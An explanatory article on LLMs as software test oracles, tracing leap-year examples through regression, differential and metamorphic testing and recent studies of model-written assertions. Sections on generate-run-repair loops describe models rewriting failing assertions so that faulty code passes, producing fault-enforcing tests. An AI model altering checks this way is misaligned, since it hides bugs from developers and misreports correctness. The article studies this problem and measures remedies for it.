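# Language models as test oracles, and how much human review they can replace

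## What a test oracle is and what people do when they review test results

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output or behaviour is correct. The term dates from William Howden's work in 1978, and for decades afterwards the oracle was either ordinary software or a person looking at the result. Large language models now do some of this work, both by writing checks that other software runs and by judging code, test failures and screens directly. Teams that use them this way want to spend less human time on review, and how much they can save depends first on what the human reviewers were doing.

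### The parts of a test

A test has four parts: an input, the program under test, the output that the program produces, and the oracle. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate them with a function called isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a century year also has to divide by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. In the programming language Python the function could look like this:

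```python
def isLeapYear(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A program that checks for leap years returns False for the input 1900. The input, program and output don't show whether False is correct. To judge that, the oracle needs a fact from outside the run, namely that 1900 was not a leap year.

The usual place to store such a fact is an assertion, a line in a test stating a condition that must hold, so that the test fails if it does not:

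```python
assert isLeapYear(1900) == False
```

A condition can be true and still check very little. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) gives the example of a stack, a data structure that adds and removes items at one end. The test adds two items and asserts that the stack is not empty. A faulty stack that loses the first item would also pass.

For the same reason, running a faulty line is not enough to find the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault when the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one, and detects it only if the oracle also flags the output. Suppose a programmer forgets the century rule for leap years and writes just `year % 4 == 0`. The input 1900 triggers the fault, because the function returns True when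 it should return False. The input 2024 does not, because True is correct. But if the test checks only that the function returns True or False, it passes even for 1900 and does not detect the fault.

### The oracle problem

Anyone can look up the right answers for isLeapYear, but for most programs this is impossible or takes great effort. In the extreme case, people wrote the program because they did not know the answer. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable way to tell correct output from incorrect output. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed attempts to solve it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), and saw the oracle as the bottleneck of test automation. Researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with considerable success, but this work did not help anyone check the outputs. A tool can quickly run isLeapYear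 on ten thousand years, but a person or another program still has to determine which answers are right.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function D that takes a record, a, of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false (not acceptable). D may be partial, with no answer for some records. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. They also define an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general no oracle can be both, so anyone who sets one up is also choosing whether to tolerate wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, or some of both.

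Partial oracles are often easy to find. The leap-year pattern repeats every 400 years, so isLeapYear should give the same answer for any year and for that year plus 400. A tester can check this without knowing the right answer for any year. Testers call such a rule, which links several runs of the same program, a metamorphic relation. This one is correct and easy to check, but it misses the fault described above. The faulty code, `year % 4 == 0`, wrongly returns True for both 1900 and 2300, so the two answers agree.

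The survey sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups. In 317 the oracle came from a formal specification, a specification being an explicit description of intended behaviour that a person can inspect. In 245 it came from something else, such as the program's documentation or an earlier version, and in 76 from general knowledge, for instance that a program should not crash. Only 56 dealt with the case in which no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. Yet Barr and colleagues describe manual checking as the normal state of affairs in industry. Their counts rest on keyword searches and are rough, but the research had plainly gone mostly to the better-equipped cases. (For oracles that involve language models, Mughal and Bilal now distinguish seven sources that a verdict can rest on.)

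### Regression tests, mutants and wrong verdicts

One common way around the oracle problem is to assume that the program's current behaviour is correct. A regression test checks whether later changes break existing behaviour. If isLeapYear(1900) returns False today, a tool can record that result, and the test will fail if someone later speeds up the function and drops the century rule. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) draw on a decade of testing work at Meta and point out that a test that has to pass on the current version cannot catch a bug already in it. If today's function wrongly returns True for 1900, the tool records True, and the test will fail when someone fixes the bug.

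To find out whether their tests notice anything, testers plant faults on purpose. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault, such as isLeapYear without its last clause:

```python
return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

This mutant wrongly returns False for 2000. Tests that check only 1900 and 2024 pass on it. A test that expects True for 2000 fails, which testers call killing the mutant.

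An oracle can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on something defective, as when a reviewer approves code that treats 1900 as a leap year. A false rejection is a verdict of "defective" on something correct, as when a reviewer rejects correct code because they believe 2000 was not a leap year. The more familiar terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here because researchers use them in opposite senses. Molina and colleagues use "positive" to mean an alarm, while Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, use it to mean a verdict that the code meets its requirement.

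| | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and colleagues, Harman and colleagues | false negative | false positive |
| Jin and Chen | false positive | false negative |
| Barr and colleagues | the oracle is not sound | the oracle is not complete |

A tool with "2% false positives" may rarely waste a developer's time with false alarms or rarely let a bug through, depending on whether "positive" means that the tool reported a bug or that it judged the output correct.

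### Three jobs of a human reviewer

Teams that plan to automate "review" may mean quite different things by the word. Barr and colleagues divided the human effort in testing into writing oracles and evaluating outcomes. To work out how much review a language model can replace, it helps to separate three jobs: confirming that expected values are right, deciding whether a failing test shows a real bug or a bad test, and deciding whether a change may be merged into the shared code.

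Harman and colleagues describe how engineers at Meta confirm the expected values in tests written by two tools that use language models, TestGen-LLM and ACH. Each tool proposes a test that passes on the current code, and an engineer checks that it should pass. With TestGen-LLM, the engineer also has to judge whether the test is likely to catch future bugs. ACH removes the need for that judgment by supplying a mutant that only the new test kills.

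The judgment left to the engineer can be subtle. In one of their examples, a new product record should start with an empty list of supplier locations, and the test asserts `not locs`. In Python, that condition holds both for an empty list and for None, which means there is no list at all. If the current code returns None by mistake, the test passes and people believe the code is more correct than it is. A stricter assertion, that the value is not None and has length zero, would expose the bug. Running the tests does not reveal which assertion is right, so someone has to know that the program should produce a list.

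The second job is to find out why a test failed. Holmes (2017) studied real test failures in 61 projects that used Travis CI, a service that runs tests automatically, and classified them by how the developers had resolved them. Some came from bugs in the program, some from broken or obsolete tests, and some from flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code. In car electronics, the test equipment can also be at fault. Fruth and Pretschner describe test rigs that engineers develop at the same time as the control units they are testing. The fault is often in the rig, and people spend a lot of time going through failed runs by hand to find out. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers who misjudge the cause may end up debugging a program that works.

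A test can also become wrong without anyone changing it. Harman and colleagues imagine a function that cannot handle an empty value, and a test that fails whenever other code passes the function one. Then a developer rewrites the function to handle empty values. After that, the test's failures are false alarms, because what people want from the program has changed.

This is why a person often has to answer the question. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests which pass on the old version of the code and fail on a proposed new one. Such a failure may indicate a bug or an intended change. The team sent 41 engineers a short chat message asking whether they had meant the behaviour to change. Eight of these messages led to confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers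 said that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes.

Test results inform the decision to merge a change but don't settle it. Jin and Chen describe code review as a way to check for defects, check maintainability (how easily others can work with the code later) and pass on knowledge within a team. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, also notes that developers use review to understand a change as well as to find defects in it. Even a perfect oracle would not serve most of these purposes. Judging test failures and reviewing code do overlap in practice, however. Becker and colleagues found that their automatic assessors rated test failures as false alarms significantly more often on changes that human reviewers accepted, and as real bugs significantly more often on changes that reviewers refused. This is a tendency across many changes, and a reviewer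 can still refuse a particular change for reasons that tests don't cover.

### What the model does

A language model can contribute to a test oracle in two main ways. The first is to write the oracle. For example, given a comment that explains leap years, the model can produce the line `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False`, which ordinary test software then runs without the model. A person can read the assertion, correct it and keep it for years, and every run applies the same condition.

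The model can also act as the oracle and give the verdict itself. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), and a model in this role is a model judge. In the simplest of Jin and Chen's experiments, the model receives a requirement in plain English and a piece of code, and answers yes or no on whether the code meets the requirement, without running any tests. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models. A no on a correct program is a false rejection, and a yes on a buggy one is a false acceptance. A bare verdict leaves no assertion for anyone to inspect, but both studies also tried a longer prompt that asks the model to explain a rejection and propose a fix, which at least gives a developer something to check.

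Most research so far concerns the writing role. Mughal and Bilal screened 2,436 records from three databases, followed up citations, and ended with 83 peer-reviewed studies, 81% of them from 2025 or later. In 65 the model wrote an oracle that some other mechanism then checked, in 16 the model was itself the judge, and in 2 it validated an oracle from another source. In an earlier count, Molina and colleagues similarly found that 29 of 37 studies dealt with assertions in unit tests, which exercise one small piece of a program at a time. Some systems mix the roles. A model's judgment played some part in the pass-or-fail decision in 22 of the 83 studies, and human review did in 11. These publication counts are a poor guide to how often companies use models in either role.

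Neither role corresponds to exactly one of the reviewer's three jobs. A model that writes assertions saves someone the typing, but the team still has to decide whether a person will confirm the expected values. Meta kept that check for TestGen-LLM and ACH. A model judge could replace a person in any of the three jobs, depending on whether it receives a proposed assertion, a failed test or a patch (a proposed change to existing code).

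When a team or vendor reports that a tool has replaced human review, readers need to know which task people stopped doing. Becker and colleagues report, from a manual study of 600 changes, that model judges helped cut the human review load by about 70%. That load consisted of sorting test failures into likely bugs and likely false alarms, and human reviewers still decided whether to accept a change. The figure is therefore not evidence that a team can safely merge changes without human review or stop checking the expected values in its tests. Likewise, a model that is excellent at confirming expected values might still be poor at telling a real bug from a bad test.

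## Choosing what the verdict will rest on

Once a team knows which of a reviewer's jobs it wants to automate, it has to decide what the verdicts will rest on. If a test fails and a developer insists that the code is right, someone has to settle the dispute by pointing to a requirement, another program's answer, an earlier version of the code, or a colleague's opinion. Mughal and Bilal call this the source of an oracle's authority and recommend asking about it first, because identical assertions can rest on different grounds. For example, `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False` may come from a written rule about century years or from a model's guess that happened to be right.

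### Seven sources and one faulty function

The table applies Mughal and Bilal's seven sources to the faulty function `year % 4 == 0`, which returns True for 1900.

| Source | What one could point to | Verdict on True for 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description that includes the century rule | Rejects it |
| Current code | The function's own present output | Accepts it |
| Separate reference implementation | Python's built-in `calendar.isleap`, which returns False | Rejects it |
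| Earlier version | What the function returned last month | Rejects it only if last month's version was right |
| Model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | Rejects it if the model applies the century rule |
| Criteria supplied by a person | A reviewer's decision, or a checklist for this one run | Rejects it if the person thinks of the century rule |
| Implicit signals | The program did not crash and returned True or False | Accepts it |

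Two of the seven can't catch this fault. A comparison with the current code misses it because that code already contains it, and a check for crashes misses it because a wrong True doesn't cause one. Whether the other five catch it depends on the details. For example, if the specification only mentions divisibility by 4, the faulty function meets it.

A reference can be wrong too. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel copied this error from Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program, so that both would number dates the same way. A tester who used Excel as the reference would accept a function that treats 1900 as a leap year and reject a correct one.

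An oracle's source is easy to misjudge. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is reached, but not what it rests on. Of the 22 studies in the review where a model's judgment helped decide pass or fail, 9 relied mainly on the model's own knowledge, 8 on a specification, 3 on a person's criteria, and one each on an earlier version and the current code. An instruction such as "decide whether this output is correct" doesn't count as a specification, because it doesn't describe what the program should do. If the prompt also includes a docstring (a programmer's description of a function, kept with the code) that explains leap years, the verdict rests on a specification that a person can inspect.

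The source of the description also matters. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a docstring generated from buggy code still depends on that code, even if the next model sees only the docstring. If a team asks one model to document `year % 4 == 0` and another to write tests from that documentation, the second row of the table still applies.

### Differential testing

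A tester can often get a verdict without knowing the right answer. One way is to run two or more programs that should behave alike and look for disagreements, which is called differential testing. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used it on compilers for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. The procedure was roughly this:

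1. A generator writes a random C program.
2. Several compilers translate it, and each translated version runs.
3. A script compares the results. It keeps the case if the outputs differ, or if the compiler under test crashes or never finishes. If everything agrees, it throws the case away.
4. The tester cuts the kept case down to the shortest program that still shows the difference, and works out whether the compiler under test is at fault.

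This replaces human effort with computing time. For example, a tester could run the faulty isLeapYear and `calendar.isleap` on every year from 1 to 10,000. The two disagree on 75 years, all century years not divisible by 400. The tester doesn't have to check the other 9,925 answers, and the cause is obvious after looking at two or three of the 75.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) states the method's principle: if programs that should meet the same specification give different outputs for the same input, at least one has a bug. This is true only when the specification allows a single output. McKeeman ran into exceptions because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two correct compilers can give different outputs. The same thing happens with network protocols. *CornerCase* (2026) describes a tool that compares protocol implementations and passes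 the disagreements, about five at a time, to a language model, which explains each one and scores from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug. The tool still relies on other implementations for the comparison, but it relies partly on the model to decide which disagreements deserve a person's attention.

Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because programs can share a fault. Excel and Lotus 1-2-3 both treat 1900 as a leap year because Excel copied Lotus. Mughal and Bilal therefore grade references by independence, ranking a separately developed program highest and several versions written by the same model lowest. Testing many inputs helps if the programs share only some of their faults. Excel handles 2100 correctly, so comparing the faulty isLeapYear with Excel on 2100 would expose the fault, even though comparing them on 1900 would not.

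### Metamorphic relations

The other way needs only one program. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. And if the route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. In the paper's example, a faulty program gives 34 as the distance from c to a, via d and b. Running the program from a to c, and in two legs with a stop at b, exposes the fault without anyone knowing the right distance for any of these runs.

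*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the general form of a metamorphic relation, which has an input part, R<sub>i</sub>, and an output part, R<sub>o</sub>. Whenever the inputs satisfy R<sub>i</sub>, the outputs must satisfy R<sub>o</sub> (R<sub>i</sub> ⇒ R<sub>o</sub>). The tester picks a source input, changes it to get one or more follow-up inputs, runs the program on all of them, and reports a failure if the outputs break the relation. Once someone has written the relation, it works for any number of inputs.

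The relation in the previous section, that isLeapYear gives the same answer 400 years later, doesn't detect the missing century rule. A different relation, that exactly one of any four consecutive century years is a leap year, does detect it. With 1900 as the source input and 2000, 2100 and 2200 as the follow-up inputs, the faulty function returns True for all four, so the test fails, although it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues designed their relations around mistakes programmers tend to make in each kind of program, which is probably why their examples work so well. A relation chosen without a likely mistake in mind may detect very few faults.

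Passing a check based on a metamorphic relation doesn't prove much either. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a relation as a necessary property of the algorithm, so a correct program must satisfy it, but many incorrect programs may satisfy it too.

A false relation is a worse problem. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies this as the method's lasting weakness, because people often guess relations, mine them from data or crowdsource them. Mathematical optimization is an exception, since its theory supplies relations with proofs. The plausible relation "four years after a leap year comes another leap year" holds for every leap year from 1904 to 2092 but fails for 1896, because 1900 was not a leap year. A test that uses this relation on 1896 rejects the correct function and accepts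 the faulty one.

Comparing the outputs can also cause false alarms. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on language models, using relations such as "a paraphrase of the input should not change the answer". When they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real failures. Some false alarms came from paraphrases that had changed the meaning, and others from answers that differed but were both acceptable. Terragni expects fewer false alarms for code, where outputs are easier to compare.

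A metamorphic relation rests on one of the same seven sources. The century relation, for example, rests on the calendar rule, which is a specification. If a model had proposed the relation and nobody had checked it against the rule, it would rest on the model's knowledge.

### What the published studies rest on

In 35 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the verdict rests mainly on a specification, usually one in ordinary language such as a docstring or a requirement. It rests mainly on the current code in 17 studies, the model's own knowledge in 17, a person's criteria in 7, a separate reference in 5 and an earlier version in 2. No study relies mainly on implicit signals, partly because the review excluded studies where a model only supplied inputs and the verdict depended on whether the program crashed.

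In 42 of the 83 studies, just over half, the oracle used no specification. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their screening missed about four eligible studies. If all four used specifications, the share would fall just below half, but it would still be large. Working without a specification makes an oracle usable on everyday software, which often has no written one, but it leaves a developer with less to check a verdict against when it looks wrong.

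The counts don't show which source gives the fewest wrong verdicts. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust a verdict, but they present this as a conceptual claim and did not measure error rates by source. They also accept that a bad specification can be less reliable than a well-tested reference. They excluded preprints, so the review under-represents work so far released only in that form.

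The underlying studies would not settle the matter anyway, because of how they score oracles. In 52 of the 83, the researchers compared the oracle with one they already considered correct, and in 19 they inspected it by hand. Only 13 used mutants, which are versions of a program with planted faults, to check whether the oracle catches them. Similarity to a known oracle can mislead in both directions. Suppose the known oracle is `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False`. The line `assert isLeapYear(1900) == True` differs from it by one word and is wrong, while `assert not isLeapYear(1900)` looks less similar and is right. Similarity scores also do little to reveal weak assertions, the correctness problem that the most studies report (38). Only 11 report assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. A team comparing tools should ask how many planted faults each one caught.

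### Which source suits which work

When developers translate a working program into another language, the old program is the obvious reference for checking the new one. Kling (2026) used AI coding agents to translate part of the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in about two weeks. Kling required byte-for-byte identical output from the two versions, and found no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. According to Ladybird (2026), developers can also run both versions in lockstep to compare their output.

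Existing tests can serve the same purpose if they don't depend on the old language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so Sumner could use the same suite, with about a million assertions, to check the new version. Sumner also had separate instances of Claude look for bugs in each change. One bug they found would have made the program free the same memory twice.

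Testing a port against the old program doesn't check whether the old behaviour was right, because the old program's bugs count as correct. Sometimes users want those bugs kept. Microsoft keeps the 1900 error because fixing it would shift almost every date in existing Excel worksheets by one day. Comparing outputs also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so those need separate tests.

**A refactoring.** Refactoring restructures code without changing what it does, so the natural basis for the verdict is the behaviour of the old version. Relying on the existing tests alone is risky because they can miss changes in behaviour. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 or 2,000 generated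 inputs. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the refactorings changed the program's behaviour. The existing tests passed on 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%.

The models in that study, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o, are old, and current ones may well break code less often, but a better model doesn't fix the thin test suites. Before versions can be compared, someone has to establish which inputs the program is supposed to handle. In the work that Dristi and Dwyer build on, GPT-4 proposed these limits on the inputs and people checked them. *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a public tool that automates more of the process and needs no existing tests. As with a port, the comparison misses bugs that were there before the change and differences that the generated inputs don't trigger.

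**A new feature** has no earlier version and usually no reference, so the best option is to write down what it should do. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this helps. Models wrote 48 drafts of eight small functions from short descriptions that left out some edge cases, and 30 drafts had bugs. One of those models then wrote tests for all 48 without seeing them. Its tests caught 18 of the 30 buggy drafts when it had only the short description and advice to try invalid inputs and edge cases, and all 30 when it also had a list of the intended rules. With the same rules in a plain paragraph, its tests caught 27, so the content mattered much more than the format.

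The rules also prevented false rejections. On three trickier functions, the tests written without rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for the tests written with them. One function turns positive numbers into Excel column names. Without the rules, the model repeatedly tested this function on 0 and assumed it should raise an error, although nobody had asked for that behavior.

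These conditions were favourable because Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks with hidden edge cases and wrote both the rules and the final checks. However, the gap was even larger on six tasks based on published standards (100% of bugs caught, against 32%). *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* reports, by contrast, that test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even with explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger them. That study deliberately kept only the hardest faults, which probably explains much of the difference.

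Anything a specification's author forgot also goes unchecked. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were all accurate, so a developer could not have told from their results that the other 24 bugs were there.

**A visual interface.** For apps and web pages, researchers often have a model judge the screen from its own knowledge, because an executable specification rarely exists. Mughal and Bilal consider this the least anchored option and suggest combining it with human review or an independent check. If the team has written requirements for a screen, it can give them to the model so the verdict rests partly on something a person can inspect.

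As Liang and colleagues note, reaching a screen shows only that the tool could navigate there, and someone still has to decide whether the screen meets its requirements. Suppose a tool reaches an online shop's checkout page, where the layout is tidy and the total is plausible, but a promised 10% discount is missing. The model can't detect the error unless someone has included the discount in its input.

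## Having a model write the tests' expected results

Even if a team chooses a good basis for its tests' verdicts, the tests a model writes may not use it. Suppose the team wants its leap-year tests to follow a written description of the calendar rule. If the tool also shows the model the code, runs each test, and keeps only the tests that pass, the expected results may come from the code instead of the description.

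### Generate, run, repair

Most tools that generate tests with a language model use some version of the same loop. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications and described the usual parts:

1. The tool gives the model some code, a change or a requirement, often with related material from the project.
2. The model writes a test, including the expected result.
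3. The tool compiles and runs the test.
4. If something goes wrong, the tool sends back the error message and the model revises the test.
5. The tool keeps the test if it passes, and drops it if it still fails after a set number of attempts.

*CoverUp* (2024) describes a typical Python tool. The tool first measures coverage, the share of the code that the existing tests run, and then asks the model for tests of the parts they miss. If a new test doesn't compile, fails to run or doesn't increase coverage, the tool asks the model in the same conversation to improve it.

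Much of this repair is useful, because a first draft often lacks an import or sets up an object incorrectly. Repair becomes a problem when the assertion fails. The faulty function from earlier, `year % 4 == 0`, returns True for 1900. If a model correctly applies the century rule and writes `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False`, the test fails, and the error message doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong. The easiest way to make the test pass is to change False to True, and the tool then keeps the test.

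A developer whose new test fails would normally consider both explanations. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, point out that test generators assume that the code is right, so they repair or discard the test. To measure the consequences, they run each generated test on a faulty version of the code and on the correct version, which gives four classes:

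| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Example for the faulty isLeapYear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False` |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `assert isLeapYear(1900) == True` |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `assert isLeapYear(2024) == True` |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `assert isLeapYear(2023) == True` |

A tool that keeps only tests that pass on the current code therefore drops every fault-revealing test, however good the model is. If the code is faulty, the remaining tests are either weak or fault-enforcing. A fault-enforcing test does no visible harm at first. It raises the coverage figure and makes True for 1900 look intentional. Like any regression test that records a bug, it fails once someone fixes the code.

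Older generators such as EvoSuite produce such tests too. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, warned that the problem could be worse with language models because they can also invent expected results. But there was reason to hope that they would do better, because they can use names and comments and were trained on a great deal of other code, whereas EvoSuite has no information about concepts such as leap years.

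### Early evidence on what models copy

Researchers had already trained smaller neural networks to write assertions. ATLAS predicted a test's missing assertion from the rest of the test and the code under test. TOGA first predicted whether the code should raise an exception (an error that interrupts normal execution). If not, it ranked a few candidate assertions built from rules. *TOGLL* (2024) used language models with extra training on this task. It produced about 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA and 4.9 times as many correct exception checks, though about a quarter of its assertions raised false alarms.

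*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) gives these figures in its background section. Its own experiment addressed the more basic question of whether models go by what the code should do or by what it does. The researchers showed four models some Java code, a test and a correct assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In one condition the code was right, and in another it contained a planted fault. The answer should be yes both times, because a fault in the code doesn't change what the code is supposed to do.

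The models accepted correct assertions less often when the code was faulty. With the documentation and the whole surrounding class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions alongside correct code and 47% alongside faulty code. The gap was larger for GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, which accepted 92% and 65%. In one case a model rejected a correct assertion because it took the method's expected return value, −2, from the faulty code. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern.

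Test and variable names affect a model's accuracy because they often hint at what the developer intended. The name `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, for example, reveals the expected result. When the researchers replaced such names with `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging correct assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. This is a problem for tools that have EvoSuite write the first part of a test and a language model add the assertion, because EvoSuite also uses names like `test0` and `var0`.

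Konstantinou and colleagues concluded that models mainly capture a program's actual behaviour. However, they compared correct and faulty code only when models were judging assertions. When the models wrote assertions, the code was always correct. The experiment therefore suggested, but did not directly show, that models would copy faults into the tests they write.

### Tests written from faulty code

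In the follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write solutions to short Python tasks. From the wrong solutions, they excluded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests that the model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

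Seeing the code caused most of this loss. Models given both the description and the code detected on average 13 percentage points fewer faults than models given only the description. Removing the description lowered detection by only about 2 more points, so it hardly helped once models could see the code. The researchers also asked models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests afterwards, but detection stayed at least 13 points below the level reached with the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing the code.

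Models wrote at least as many tests after seeing the code as they did from descriptions alone, with similar line coverage, but the description-only tests detected more faults. For example, the 4,374 tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from descriptions alone caught more faults than the 7,789 it wrote when it checked its own work. The description-only tests detected more faults even though they often triggered fewer, probably because the other tests reached the faults but had the wrong expected values.

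In this study, the repair step fixed only compilation errors and the tool did not require tests to pass, so discarding failing tests can't explain the gap. Showing the model faulty code and keeping only passing tests are two separate problems, and many tools have both.

The same effect appears with bugs from real software, which is not much like short programming exercises. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested 11 models, including larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 318 Java methods with 233 known defects from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs and their fixes. Models wrote significantly more fault-enforcing tests and fewer tests that found the bug when they were given the buggy version of a method instead of the fixed one.

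One of the bugs was in a Java method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat them as equal if they contain the same characters, even if they are stored in different kinds of objects. The buggy version returned false for a String and a StringBuilder that both contained "abc". A model given this code wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal.

Zhao and colleagues then tried a remedy for code that has no written description. The model writes a docstring saying what the method is meant to do, then writes the tests from the docstring without seeing the code. In the "abc" example, the new test correctly expected the two texts to be equal. Across the benchmark, the technique produced fewer fault-enforcing tests and more tests that found bugs. It did not help much when the code stayed in the prompt next to the docstring, so the tool has to remove the code. On correct code,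 the technique caused about as many false alarms as the usual approach.

This result qualifies the warning by Liang and colleagues about docstrings generated from buggy code. Such docstrings can still carry a bug into the tests. But describing a method's purpose makes a model use the method's name and context as well as each line of code, and the model recovered the right behaviour for a considerable fraction of the buggy methods.

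### Completing developers' tests

Other studies report better results, though on a different question. A model tested on a public collection like Defects4J may have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. To avoid this, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, collected 13,866 assertions that developers of 135 Java projects had added after 1 September 2024, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. They removed each assertion and asked ten open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to write it from the rest of the test and the methods the test calls.

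The best models matched the developer's assertion about 29% of the time, counting a match when either line contained the other. The smallest model matched about 3% of the time. Giving the models code from the surrounding classes made little difference. Since this measure misses correct assertions that are worded differently, the researchers also planted mutants in a few projects and measured how many the tests killed. Tests with the model's assertions killed 43% on average, compared with 45% for tests with the developers' assertions.

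These two percentages are close, but they come from only four projects and 79 generated assertions. Of the 79, 32 did not compile, 8 failed and 39 passed. The model's assertions killed fewer mutants than the developers' in three of the projects and more in the fourth (79% against 61%). Without the fourth project, the averages would be about 31% for the model and 40% for the developers. Developers often check for an exact value that a model can't predict, and the model's replacement tends to be correct but weaker.

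Molinelli and colleagues checked the assertions by hand and found that all 39 passing ones were right and all 8 failing ones were wrong. So on these four projects, dropping the failing assertions removed only mistakes. But the task was to complete a developer's test, and the code already passed the developer's own assertions. This result doesn't show what a model would do if the code were faulty and had no test yet.

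### Working from requirements alone

If showing the code causes much of the trouble, a natural experiment is to leave it out completely. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, did this for ten real bugs from Lang, one of the Defects4J projects. For each bug they:

- compared the buggy and fixed code and described the intended behaviour in everyday language;
- wrote their own reference oracle for that behaviour;
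- gave five models the description and the basic form of the method (such as its name and return type), and asked for Java code that would serve as an oracle;
- ran the models' oracles on a set of test cases and compared the verdicts with the reference.

DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the reference on 89% of cases on average, Llama-3 on 87% and Qwen-3 on 84%. The smaller models, Gemma-3n and Mistral-7B, reached 71% and 66%. Four of the five agreed more with the reference than with the actual program, which is desirable in an oracle based on a requirement.

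Results varied widely from bug to bug, which the averages don't show. All five models handled a time-zone rule perfectly, but none did well on a rule for choosing a number's type by how many digits it has. Their F1 scores on that rule (which penalize both missed cases and false ones, with 1 the best) ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of how technical or ambiguous each requirement was did not predict which ones would be hard, though ten requirements are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

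The study is a pilot, as Ma and Eisty say. It shows that models can write a workable oracle without seeing the code. It can't rank the top three models, because one bug can shift a ten-bug average by several points, and it doesn't establish what error rate a team should expect. The design probably helped the models in two ways. The researchers wrote the requirements after seeing the fixes, so each one described the behaviour that the original programmer had got wrong. The bugs have also been public for years, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. However, none of the five models tested was among the strongest available in 2026.

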